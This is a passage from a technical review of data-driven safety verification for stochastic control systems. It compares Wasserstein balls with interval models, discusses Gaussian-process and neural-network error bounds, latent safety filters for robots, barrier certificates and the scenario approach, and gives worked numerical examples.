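| System with multiplicative noise | 4,740 | 0.034 | 0.452 |
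| System with multiplicative noise | 466,000 | 0.004 | 0.323 |
| Vehicle with position and heading | 100,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.498 |
| Vehicle with position and heading | 500,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.447 |

In simulations from random starting states, the success rates always lay within the bounds. The pendulum run with 100,000 samples reached the two-hour limit for computing a policy, so its gap may be partly due to the computation not finishing.

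The amount of data was clearly the limiting factor for the pendulum and the vehicle with the carpet. For the system with multiplicative noise, the radius fell by a factor of about eight but the gap fell by less than a third, which suggests that most of the remaining gap comes from the grid. The result for the last vehicle is discouraging, because the average gap was still 0.447 with 500 million samples, which would take 579 days of continuous driving to collect at ten transitions a second.

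With all 10,000 samples kept separate, building the pendulum's abstraction did not finish within eight hours. Gracia and colleagues merged the samples into 43 clusters and increased the radius to account for the merging, but only from 0.177 to 0.186. Building the abstraction then took five and a half minutes.

### Balls and intervals compared

Intervals limit each cell's probability separately, while a Wasserstein ball limits the total movement of probability, so moving more probability to one distant cell means less can be moved to another. Suppose a cart moves along a track of one-metre cells, and all the samples put it in the middle of the same cell. The two neighbouring cells are safe, and all cells beyond them are unsafe. The ball has a radius of 0.1 metres.

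The nearest unsafe point is 1.5 metres away, so the ball allows an unsafe probability of at most 0.1/1.5, or 0.067. The tightest intervals that contain the ball allow 0.2. The cart's own cell has a lower bound of 0.8, because leaving it takes a move of only half a metre, and that leaves 0.2 to distribute among the other cells. The nearest unsafe cells on each side have upper bounds of 0.067 and the next ones 0.04. These four bounds add up to more than 0.2, so the whole 0.2 can go to unsafe cells. That distribution moves the cart an average of about 0.37 metres, far more than the ball permits. The finite model of Gracia and colleagues falls in between, allowing 0.1, because it counts a move of two cells as 1 metre.

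The difference compounds over many steps. *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty* (Gracia, Boskos and colleagues, 2022) compares the two shapes on a vehicle that must reach a target within 40 steps on a 40 × 40 grid. With the same radius of 0.005, the average gap was 0.05 with the ball and 0.83 with intervals, and the interval model also failed to produce a policy that carried out the task. Keeping the ball makes nature's problem harder, since sorting the next states no longer solves it. A standard linear-programming routine took 10.1 hours. A reformulation with two unknowns per problem cut this to 76 seconds, compared with 3.9 seconds for the intervals.

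This is a fair comparison of shapes, but it doesn't provide a guarantee from data. The experiment used ten noise samples, and the radius was a tuning parameter. If we cut the noise off at four standard deviations, it fits in a square about 0.06 wide. Fournier's bound for ten samples is then about 0.05, ten times the radius used, before any allowance for confidence. Gaps also grew quickly with the radius, to 0.18 at 0.01 and 0.33 at 0.015. The radius need not come from data, though. In another experiment, the same authors chose it to cover a change in the noise, such as a 70% increase in its variance.

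Intervals work better when the noise has many dimensions, because the error in an observed frequency shrinks as 1/√N in any dimension. With a million samples and an error probability of 10⁻¹⁵ for each interval, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an event that never occurred to about 0.4%. In six dimensions, the same number of samples gives a ball of radius 0.2, which does not limit the probability of a crash that requires a gust less than 0.2 away from the recorded ones.

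Several of the same researchers later returned to intervals. In *Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances*, Gracia, Laurenti and colleagues (2024) criticise methods based on Wasserstein balls for needing many samples and for assuming properties of the noise, such as its range, that are often unknown in practice. They also explain that intervals alone fail because of the problem that DARSY's two-phase sampling avoids. The upper bounds of unseen cells are small, but they add up to at least one, so nature can assign all the probability to those cells. Value iteration starts with a value of zero everywhere except at the goal, so nature can put all the probability on cells with value zero, and the values outside the goal stay at zero. A finer grid makes this worse. In a vehicle example with a million noise samples, the guarantee was zero over much of the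 state space, and ten times as many samples gave almost the same result.

To fix this, they keep the intervals and add two constraints. The first gives groups of neighbouring cells their own intervals. The second requires nearly all the probability to stay within the region the system can reach under a learned range of noise. DARSY's blocks and its single bound for unlikely cells serve the same purposes. The learned range is a ball just large enough to hold all the recorded noise values. About 20,700 samples are enough to show, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, that the range contains at least 99.9% of the noise, by the same rule that gave 299 days in the weather example. This removes the need to know a bound on the noise in advance. The confidence level again has to cover every interval, but the paper reports that the method needs up to a thousand times fewer samples than earlier methods.

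### Carrying a ball forward through time

Sometimes the unknown distribution is that of the state itself at a future time. For example, a sensor with a limited range may see many passing drones, each briefly and at a different time. Boskos, Cortés and Martínez (2019), in *Data-driven ambiguity sets with probabilistic guarantees for dynamic processes*, use the equations of motion to move every old observation forward to the time of interest. The observations then count as samples from the same distribution, so a ball around them has the usual guarantee.

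Waiting longer provides more samples, but the dynamics may also spread the states out, and the radius is proportional to the spread. With two state variables and one new trajectory per second, the radius shrinks only if the spread grows more slowly than roughly the square root of time. Objects with different constant velocities spread out in proportion to time, so the radius grows despite the additional data.

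If the equations are slightly wrong or disturbances act in the meantime, old observations also become inaccurate. Suppose that each second of age adds an error of 1 millimetre, and that n samples, taken one per second, give a statistical radius of 1/√n metres. The latest 100 samples then give a total radius of about 0.15 metres, of which 0.05 is the average error from age. The latest 1,000 give about 0.53 metres, of which 0.5 is from age. Boskos and colleagues derive an effective sampling horizon, which is how far back the data remain useful.

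*High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (Boskos, Cortés and Martínez, 2024) extends the approach to linear systems with random disturbances and noisy sensors that measure only part of the state. An observer, an algorithm that reconstructs the state from the measurements, estimates the state for each trajectory, and the ball is centred on these estimates. Its radius is the sum of two terms, one for the limited number of trajectories and one for the errors in the estimates. More trajectories reduce the first term but don't make the individual estimates more accurate. The initial states and disturbances must be bounded, and the engineers must know how heavy the tails of the sensor noise are.

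Without new measurements, whether the ball keeps growing depends on the dynamics. Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti (2025), in *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise*, consider systems whose next state is f(x) plus noise, where both the starting distribution and the noise distribution lie in known balls. The exact set of possible distributions after a few steps is intractable, so they enclose it in a new ball at every step. They replace the centre of the current ball with finitely many points, move these through f and add the noise. If L is the Lipschitz constant of f, the radius after k steps, θ_k, satisfies

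θ_{k+1} ≤ θ_noise + L (θ_k + δ),

where θ_noise is the radius of the noise ball and δ is the error from using finitely many points. If L is below 1, the radius never settles above (θ_noise + Lδ)/(1 − L), however long the system runs. If L is 1, this bound grows by a fixed amount per step, and if L is larger, it grows exponentially.

The paper reports the following W₂ radii after 20 steps, with a starting radius of 0.01:

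| Noise radius | Spiral | Four connected water tanks | Neural-network pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.358 | 0.433 |
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.393 | 0.620 |
| 0.1 | 0.544 | 0.748 | 2.497 |

The spiral rotates the state and scales it by 0.8 each step, so the ball's radius would approach five times the noise radius if δ were zero. In the first row, that accounts for only 0.005 of the 0.054, and nearly all the rest comes from the approximation. For the pendulum, whose dynamics are a neural network trained to imitate the real equations, any increase in the noise radius adds about 21 times as much to the final radius after 20 steps, so hardly any of the uncertainty fades. Adams and colleagues attribute the growth to the difficulty of computing tight Lipschitz-like bounds for neural networks, so the true set of distributions may be growing more slowly than the ball.

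If the true distribution lies in a W₂ ball of radius θ_k, its mean is within θ_k of the mean of the distribution at the ball's centre. Adams and colleagues conclude that, in expectation, a two-dimensional system that switches between five linear modes to avoid obstacles enters no obstacle before reaching its target. This is much weaker than a guarantee against collision, because the mean state can lie outside an obstacle even if the system hits it half the time. The collision probability at a given time is at most the probability, under the centre distribution, of being within a distance D of the obstacle, plus (θ_k/D)². With θ_k = 0.099 and D = 0.5, the added term is about 0.04, but with the pendulum's θ_k of 0.620 and the same D it exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative.

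The controller in the robust MDP observes the state at every step, so only the next gust is uncertain and there is no growing ball to propagate. Not knowing the noise distribution instead lowers the guaranteed probability of success at each step.

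## Error bounds for Gaussian-process and neural-network models of dynamics

A ball around the noise distribution helps only if the engineers know the equations of motion. If they don't, they can learn the function f that maps the current state and action to the next state, and bound the distance between the learned function and the true one at every state. All the functions within this bound form an ambiguity set. Theorems provide the bound for Gaussian processes, under assumptions that are hard to check. Neural networks can handle larger problems, but no such theorem covers their usual uncertainty estimates.

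### Predictions with error bars

Gaussian-process regression uses observations of f at some points to predict it everywhere else. At each point x it gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The user chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which expresses how closely the values of f at x and x′ are related. The most common one is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp( −|x − x′|² / 2ℓ² ),

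where the length scale ℓ sets how far the relation extends.

Without data, the model predicts 0 everywhere with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose ℓ is 1 and the engineers observe, without noise, that f(0) = y. The prediction at x becomes k(x, 0) × y, and the standard deviation becomes √(1 − k(x, 0)²). At a distance of 0.5 from the observation, the model predicts 0.88y with a standard deviation of 0.47. At a distance of 2, it predicts 0.14y with a standard deviation of 0.99, so the observation barely reduces the uncertainty there. With N observations, the calculation involves an N × N matrix, and computing time grows roughly as N³.

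For a given kernel, the standard deviation depends on where the observations are but not on their values, so the error bars do not widen if f varies much faster than the kernel implies.

### The multiplier and the function norm

Verification needs an error bound that holds at every state at once:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for all x, with probability at least 1−δ.

Setting β to 2 is tempting, because a normal variable falls within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time. But that figure applies to a single point, and it assumes that f is itself a random draw from the Gaussian process. In most proofs of uniform bounds for safe control, f is fixed and only the measurement noise is random. A widely used theorem by Chowdhury and Gopalan from 2017 then gives

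β = B + R √( 2(Γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ).

R bounds the size of the noise, and for normally distributed noise it is the standard deviation. Γ bounds how much information the observations can carry about f, and grows with the amount of data. B is an upper bound on the norm of f in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS).

This space contains the functions that one can build by adding up bumps of the kernel's shape, with any centres and heights, together with the limits of such sums. If f is the sum of bumps with heights α₁, α₂ and so on, centred at x₁, x₂ and so on, its norm is given by

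‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The norm is large if f takes large values or changes quickly compared with the kernel. For ℓ = 1, a bump with the kernel's shape and height has norm 1. Narrowing the bump to a width of 0.75 at the same height raises the norm to 1.26. At a width of 0.7, the norm is infinite, so the function is outside the space and the theorem does not apply for any B.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested what happens when β is set to 2. They generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and, for each one, 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy observations. On average, the function violated the bound at one or more points for 27% of the data sets, though this rate varied greatly between functions. These violations are unsurprising because the theorem requires a β above 10 for these functions. Far from the data, σ is close to 1, so the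 bound with β = 2 allows values only up to about 2, while a function with norm 10 can reach 10.

They also ran SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the best input to an unknown function while trying only inputs that its error bound marks as safe. With β = 2, it tried an unsafe input in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. With a valid β and the true norm, which they knew because they had constructed the function, it never tried one.

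Fiedler and colleagues conclude that no one can currently derive a numerical bound on the norm for a real system from realistic engineering knowledge. Many known formulas approach the norm from below as they include more points, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates an upper bound from data and proves safety for the resulting search algorithm. Any such estimate needs its own assumptions, because a finite sample cannot rule out a narrow bump in the function between the observed points.

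Researchers have made more progress on the rest of the formula. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem requires the model's noise variance to be set to at least about 1, even if the real noise is tiny. Fiedler and colleagues recommend a bound derived from Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, which allows the model to use the real variance and replaces Γ with a quantity computed from the data. Suppose engineers measure f 100 times at one point, with a noise standard deviation of 0.01, B = 1 and δ = 0.05. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem gives an error bound of about 0.11 at that point, while the bound derived from the thesis is about 0.005.

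Newer results improve on this again. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compared several bounds on a one-dimensional control problem. With little data, its own bound and one by Fiedler and co-authors led to a substantially higher success rate than Abbasi-Yadkori's. For noise with a known maximum size, *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives a tight bound that holds with certainty and covers functions with several outputs. The bound still requires the function to belong to the RKHS.

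### From the error bound to three verdicts

Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, turn such an error bound into an interval model. Their systems move deterministically, and the only noise is in the measurements. The method has five steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process for every action and every coordinate of the next state.
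2. Divide the state space into cells. For each cell and action, compute a box that contains the predictions for all points in the cell, and the largest standard deviation σ in the cell.
3. For each target cell, measure the gap ε between the box and the target's boundary, and find the δ for which βσ = ε. The prediction error is then at most ε with probability at least 1−δ.
4. If the box lies inside the target, set the transition interval to [1−δ, 1]. If it lies outside, set the interval to [0, δ]. If it crosses the boundary, set it to [0, 1]. With several coordinates, the product of their probabilities replaces 1−δ.
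5. Compute the lowest and highest probability of meeting the specification, over all actions and all permitted distributions.

If the specification requires a probability of at least 0.95, a cell gets the verdict "satisfies" when the lowest probability is at least 0.95 and "violates" when the highest is below 0.95. Every other cell gets "may satisfy". The first two verdicts hold for every policy that chooses among the given actions, so the engineers don't need to know how the controller works.

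The 0.95 here merges the confidence level and the success probability, which most of the methods described so far report separately. Since the motion is deterministic, the transition probabilities below 1 come from uncertainty about the function being learned. That function is the same on every run, so if the data were misleading, the system might fail every time from a starting state marked "satisfies".

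In the first experiment, a linear system with two state variables had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. An abstraction built from the true equations served as the baseline for the learned models. With 100 data points, the transition intervals were on average 48 times as wide as those of the true model, and with 2,000 points they were 16 times as wide. The computing time rose from 2.9 to 140 seconds. A nonlinear system with 2,000 data points and 16,384 cells took 38 minutes.

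The largest experiment was a simulated aircraft with a position, a heading and an existing controller. It had to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. If it entered a restricted area, it also had to have at least a 95% chance of visiting a second area. The researchers used 100,000 data points, but fitted each cell's model only to the nearest 1,000. They started with 280 cells and repeatedly split undecided ones. After 35 hours they had 309,092 cells, with these results by volume:

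| Verdict | 280 cells | 309,092 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies | 21.4% | 49.3% |
| Violates | 17.5% | 26.4% |
| May satisfy | 61.1% | 24.3% |

The analysis also exposed a weakness in the controller. For some headings and most positions in the restricted area, there was no guarantee that the aircraft would go on to the second area with the required probability.

All these results depend heavily on B. With 100 data points, B = 1 and the noise level used in the experiments, a gap of 1.11σ gives no guarantee, while a gap of 1.2σ gives an error probability below 10⁻⁵⁰. An error of 10% in B can therefore change the result from no guarantee to near certainty.

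Skovbekk and colleagues calculate B by dividing the largest value of |f| by the square root of the kernel's smallest value on the region. This formula is wrong. For example, if f is the difference between two bumps of height 1 and length scale 1, centred at 0 and 0.1, then |f| never exceeds 0.060 on the interval from 0 to 1. The formula gives B = 0.078, but the true norm is 0.100. For functions that oscillate faster, the formula can underestimate the norm by any factor. The mistake is in the proof, which compares two matrices entry by entry when it needs a condition on the matrices as a whole. The method would be sound with a valid B, but the paper does not prove its published verdicts, as it claims to.

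### When the kernel has the wrong length scale

Users rarely know the right length scale, so they normally choose the one that makes the observed data most probable. With few observations, short and long length scales may explain the data almost equally well. If the chosen length scale is too long, σ grows too slowly away from the data and the error bound is too small.

Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, use a range of length scales instead of a single choice. They put a prior distribution on the length scales (one per input), update it on the data, and find lower and upper limits that contain the true values with probability at least 1−δ. They then compute σ with the shortest length scales in the range, which makes it grow fastest away from the data, and enlarge β to cover the whole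 range. If the bound for known length scales fails with probability at most ρ, the new bound holds with probability at least (1−δ)(1−ρ).

The enlarged multiplier is very conservative. It contains the term 2‖y‖/σₙ, where ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared observations and σₙ is the noise standard deviation. For 100 observations of typical size 1 and noise of 0.1, this term alone is 200. Capone and colleagues therefore didn't use the theorem's multiplier in their experiments. They set β = 2 for all methods, which in their notation means a band of √2, or about 1.4, standard deviations. The following table gives the fraction of test points outside the band:

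| Data set | Training points | Range of length scales | Single best length scale | Average over length scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mauna Loa carbon dioxide | 50 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Boston house prices | 50 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Boston house prices | 450 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Sarcos robot arm | 850 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Sarcos robot arm | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.97 | – |

The new method was never worse than the others. For the robot arm, a single fitted length scale failed badly even with 10,000 points. However, a violation rate of 0.35 for house prices is far from a guarantee, so the experiments support computing σ in this way but do not test the theorem's own bound.

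The theorem also assumes that f is drawn randomly from a Gaussian process and that its length scales are drawn from the chosen prior. Capone and colleagues see no direct counterpart to the theorem for a fixed function with a bounded norm, and they regard this as an argument for the Bayesian view. However, the theorem gives no guarantee to a user who cannot justify the prior.

### Deep kernels

An ordinary kernel relates points only by their distance, so a Gaussian process needs many observations to learn a complicated function. Its computing time grows as N³ with the number of observations N and soon becomes prohibitive. Deep kernel learning passes each state through a neural network g and applies the kernel to the results, k(g(x), g(x′)). Observations at one state can then improve predictions at a distant state that behaves similarly. The network can learn from all the data while the Gaussian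 process uses a small part of it.

*Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) built interval models this way for systems with normally distributed noise. For a car model with five state variables, the network trained on 50,000 transitions per action and the Gaussian process used 250. At the worst of 100,000 test points, the best deep kernel's prediction was off by 0.13, compared with 0.75 for an ordinary Gaussian process. Its largest standard deviation was 0.18, compared with 0.78 for the ordinary Gaussian process.

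To build the interval model, they enclosed the network's output for each cell between linear functions, which they used to bound the prediction and the standard deviation over the cell. They compared the methods on a model of a car, with three state variables, that had to overtake a stationary car. The percentages are shares of the state space after two rounds of splitting cells, with a required success probability of 0.95.

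| Model | Time for first model | Satisfies | Violates | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian process | 4,876 min | 36.7% | 43.4% | 19.9% |
| Deep kernel, all network outputs | 489 min | 38.1% | 39.0% | 22.9% |
| Deep kernel, one output per coordinate | 434 min | 42.7% | 44.1% | 13.3% |

For the five-variable car, which was too large for the ordinary Gaussian process, the method found a policy with a guaranteed success probability of at least 0.95 on 44% of the state space and left 39% undecided. In simulations from selected starting regions, the success rates were consistent with the bounds.

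The guarantee assumes that f is a random draw from a Gaussian process with the learned kernel, and a poorly trained network can make this assumption badly wrong. For one of the four actions in a two-variable system, the true value was within two standard deviations of the prediction only 21% of the time. Adding a layer to the network or changing the training raised this figure above 95%. The researchers could detect the problem because they knew the system's true equations.

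Reed and colleagues' method can also be too optimistic about long runs, even if the Gaussian-process assumption is true. It adds the model's variance to the noise variance, so the transition probabilities treat the model error as a fresh draw at every step, although f is the same throughout. Suppose a model misjudges a boat's drift by an unknown constant amount, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per step, and nothing corrects for it. After 100 steps, the position error has a standard deviation of 10 metres. If the error were redrawn at each step, much of it would cancel and the standard deviation would be 1 metre.

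Some faster methods also keep a uniform bound. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) approximates the kernel with a fixed set of trigonometric functions, which reduces the regression to a linear problem whose size depends on the number of functions.

### Why agreement between networks is not a bound

A neural network without a Gaussian process normally gives a prediction with no estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network replaces each weight with a probability distribution, and the spread of predictions over the possible weights represents this uncertainty. Computing the exact distribution is infeasible for networks of practical size, so users approximate it. A simpler method is an ensemble of several networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data. Their predictions usually agree where the data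 determine the answer and often differ elsewhere.

But networks can agree and all be wrong. Suppose a robot pushes a block across a table, and every recorded push ends at least 10 centimetres from the edge. All the networks learn that pushing the block by a centimetre moves it by a centimetre, and they may all predict that it will keep sliding past the edge instead of falling. Their disagreement is small because they share training data and have similar built-in tendencies. A Bayesian network can fail in the same way if its prior favours simple extrapolation.

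The Gaussian-process bound assumes a limit on the norm of f, which rules out sudden drops that would make the norm too large or infinite. Neural-network ensembles have no similar assumption from which to prove a bound. In 2023, Reed and colleagues called formal error bounds for neural-network models of dynamics an open problem.

### Steering a robot away from unfamiliar states

Disagreement can still be a useful warning. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, Conference on Robot Learning, 2025) uses it with a learned world model. The model compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts how z changes after each action. A classifier gives each latent state a safety margin m(z), which is negative for a failure such as a toppled block.

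A safety filter then learns a value for each latent state, roughly

V(z) = min{ m(z), max over actions a of V(z′) },

where z′ is the predicted next latent state. A negative value means that the model predicts a failure whatever the robot does. If the robot's next action would lead to a value below a small threshold, the filter substitutes the safest action it knows.

The filter learns entirely from the world model's predictions, so errors in the model can make the filter overconfident. In one example, the training images never showed a car entering a forbidden region. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted car jumped to a safe place.

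Seo and colleagues therefore train an ensemble of five or ten small networks, each of which predicts the next latent state and estimates its randomness. They measure disagreement as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the disagreement is zero, so the measure responds to epistemic rather than aleatoric uncertainty. The filter treats any transition with too much disagreement as a failure.

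The researchers used conformal prediction to calibrate the threshold on held-out trajectories, which gives a probabilistic limit on false alarms. With a chosen probability, a new trajectory from the same source as the training data will have at most a chosen share of its transitions above the threshold. The guarantee doesn't limit how many real dangers fall below the threshold, and the researchers had no labelled examples of unfamiliar dangers from which to estimate that number.

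In a simulated driving task where the training data contained no failures, the filter with the calibrated threshold correctly identified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. When the threshold was raised by 0.3, it identified only 43% of the unsafe states.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without the top one falling off. The world model learned from 3,000 trajectories, including failures, and each filter faced 1,000 starting positions:

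| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The last filter measured how far the networks' average predictions differed, without separating out the randomness. It had slightly fewer failures than the disagreement filter but left many more tasks unfinished.

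Seo and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm playing Jenga, using 720 recorded trajectories for training. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, the tower fell less often with the disagreement filter than with a filter that covered only known failures.

These are real improvements, but a failure rate of 20% is far above what verification aims for. The researchers state that the filter is not formally guaranteed to prevent all failures. They also note that the model can be wrong about familiar transitions, and that a separate ensemble may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty.

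### Guarantees for learned world models

More recent work tries to prove a guarantee for the whole filter. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses conformal prediction to calibrate a set of alternatives around the learned latent dynamics, and computes safety for the worst one. It proves that if the set contains the true latent dynamics, the resulting value does not overestimate safety. Conformal calibration guarantees this containment only with a certain average probability, and the proof also assumes that compressing the images adds no uncertainty.

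*When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts its uncertainty set during operation. The robot compares each predicted latent state with the one it infers from the next camera image, and the safety filter becomes more cautious when the errors grow. The paper uses adaptive conformal inference, which controls how often the set fails to contain the true value over a long run but can't ensure that these failures happen when they are harmless.

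Even a perfect analysis of the latent state may not hold for the physical system, because different physical states can produce the same latent state. For example, a single photograph of a car ten metres from a wall does not show whether the car can still stop. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) define the "fiber defect" as how much the true safety varies among physical states that the encoder cannot distinguish. It measures what a certificate for the latent state guarantees about the physical system. The paper also describes work that verifies temporal-logic specifications on a finite abstraction of learned latent dynamics, much like the interval models above. That work restricts the encoder to convex functions so that the goal and the unsafe regions keep their correct form in the latent space.

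Good task performance is poor evidence that a world model is accurate enough for verification. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) tested three such models on control tasks and found that high reward did not imply faithful dynamics, particularly for models that learned from images. Part of the problem was recovering the physical state from the images, but a nonlinear relation between observation and state could also make the dynamics much harder to learn, even when the observations contained all the relevant information.

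A verified policy may also take the system to states that are rare in the training data. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026), a research agenda, therefore lists as an open problem how to certify a learned model's predictions when new interventions change the state distribution.

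## Barrier certificates and trajectory-level guarantees

Dividing the state space into cells becomes impractical for systems with many state variables, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. A barrier certificate avoids this by using a single function of the state to bound the probability of failure. Trajectory-level methods treat a whole run as one random draw, without modeling its individual steps, and use past runs to bound the probability that the next one fails.

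### How a barrier bounds the probability of failure

Suppose a random system with a fixed policy has to stay out of an unsafe region for T steps. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is never negative and meets three conditions:

- Start: B(x) ≤ η at every starting state x, for some η below 1.
- Unsafe region: B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state x.
- Growth: from every state x, the average value of B at the next state is at most B(x) + c, for some c ≥ 0.

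The probability of entering the unsafe region within T steps is then at most η + cT, a bound Kushner proved in 1967. To see why, let M be B(x) plus c times the number of steps left. M starts at η + cT or less, never becomes negative and, by the growth condition, never rises on average. It therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who cannot go into debt and never gets better than fair odds. If the gambler stops on reaching 1 or more, the average final amount is at most η + cT, so the chance of reaching 1 is also at most η + cT. Entering the unsafe region would bring M to at least 1, so the same bound applies to its probability.

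For example, let the next state be 0.5x plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The system starts between −0.5 and 0.5, and states beyond ±0.9 are unsafe. The function B(x) = (x/0.9)² is at most 0.31 at the start, and its expected increase per step is at most 0.012, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps is at most 0.49. Replacing B with (x/0.9)⁴ lowers this bound to 0.10, and (x/0.9)⁸ lowers it to 0.01. The true probability is below one in ten billion. All three bounds are valid, but their tightness depends heavily on the function chosen, and failing to find a good function does not prove that the system is unsafe.

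The term cT also weakens the guarantee with every step, even if the real risk per step is negligible. Samari and colleagues describe a variant, the k-inductive barrier certificate, that lets B rise by limited amounts for up to k−1 steps as long as it is no higher after k steps than at the start. This makes a certificate easier to find.

### Learning a barrier from transitions

Only the growth condition depends on how the system moves. Casablanca, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *LUCID*, present a tool that estimates the average in this condition from N recorded transitions, whose starting states must be independent and uniformly random. The estimate is a weighted sum of B over the recorded next states,

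Σᵢ wᵢ(x) B(xᵢ⁺), with weights w(x) = (K + NλI)⁻¹ k(x).

Here k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each recorded starting state, K contains the kernel values between every pair of recorded starting states, and λ controls the smoothing. Transitions that started near x generally have the most influence.

The same weights work for every function B, so they describe an estimate of the whole next-state distribution. In the kernel's function space (the RKHS of the previous section), this estimate is a single point, called a conditional mean embedding. An ambiguity set can then contain every distribution whose embedding lies within a distance r of the estimate. For all of them, the average of B differs from the estimated average by at most r‖B‖, where ‖B‖ is the norm of B in that space. The barrier is valid for the whole set if, at every state x,

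Σᵢ wᵢ(x) B(xᵢ⁺) + r‖B‖ ≤ B(x) + c.

The ambiguity set thus increases the permitted growth in each step by at most r‖B‖. If r‖B‖ is 0.01, the set can lower the certified probability over 15 steps by up to 15 percentage points.

LUCID searches for a barrier B that is a sum of a fixed number of sine and cosine waves, which makes all the conditions linear in the waves' amplitudes. It imposes the conditions at the points of a lattice, with a margin that covers the states in between, and solves the resulting linear program. This avoids a model with cells, but the number of lattice points still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

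| Benchmark | State variables | Steps | Lattice points | Time | Certified probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 1 | 15 | 300 | 1 s | 93.07% |
| Barr2 | 2 | 5 | 108,900 | 4 min 38 s | 63.17% |
| Barr3 | 2 | 5 | 108,900 | 3 min 20 s | 51.63% |
| Overtaking car | 3 | 5 | 343,000 | 93 min 56 s | 53.66% |

The linear system is the example above. Barr2 and Barr3 are nonlinear test systems with added noise, each with 1,000 recorded transitions. In the last benchmark, a neural network steers a car past another vehicle. In simulations from selected starting states, the systems stayed safe in about 95% to 100% of runs, so the bounds for the three harder problems are very conservative even over five steps. For the linear system, the certified probability would reach zero after about 235 steps, although the real risk would still be negligible.

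A more serious limitation is that Casablanca and colleagues computed these barriers for the estimate alone, with r = 0. The percentages therefore have no confidence level and guarantee nothing about the real system. The same is true of the 0.904 in the doorway example, which came from verifying a single estimated model.

A radius with a stated confidence would require an assumption about how smoothly the next-state distribution changes with the state. The Gaussian kernel's function space does not contain all smooth functions, although the paper suggests that it does and that the assumption is therefore mild. This kernel is the squared-exponential kernel of the previous section, where a smooth bump slightly narrower than the kernel lay outside the space.

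In *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026) use conditional mean embeddings while a controller is still learning. Their algorithm updates the policy and the barrier together, and replaces any action that is unsafe according to the current barrier. In one task, a pendulum that starts above the horizontal must balance upright without swinging through a full circle. The user chooses an acceptable probability of failure, so the method can also handle tasks that no policy can perform with complete safety. On standard control benchmarks, they report higher rewards and lower safety costs than popular alternatives. However, the algorithm treats random draws from stored transitions as independent samples, and drawing at random does not remove the dependence between transitions from the same run.

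### The scenario approach

The conditions on a barrier must hold at infinitely many states. The scenario approach, which some of the abstraction methods also used, imposes such conditions on only N randomly drawn cases. It then bounds the probability that the solution fails the conditions for a new case from the same distribution.

Suppose engineers choose d numbers, such as the coefficients of a barrier, by solving a convex optimization problem. With confidence at least 1−β, a new case violates the solution with probability at most ε if

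Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1−ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to d−1 and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of N. A simpler condition that is also sufficient is

N ≥ (2/ε) (ln(1/β) + d).

For a barrier with ten coefficients, a violation probability of 1% and a confidence of 99.9999%, the simple condition requires 4,764 cases and the exact condition requires about 3,260. With d = 1, the exact condition becomes (1−ε)^N ≤ β, the rule that gave 299 days in the weather example.

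The number of coefficients matters because the solution of a convex problem with d unknowns depends on at most d of the cases. Suppose we draw N+1 cases, set one aside and solve for the rest. The case we set aside can violate the solution only if it is one of the d or fewer cases that determine the solution for all N+1. Every case is equally likely to be the one set aside, so the average probability of a violation is at most d/(N+1). In the example, this bound is about 0.3%. The formula's limit of 1% is higher because it allows for an unlucky sample.

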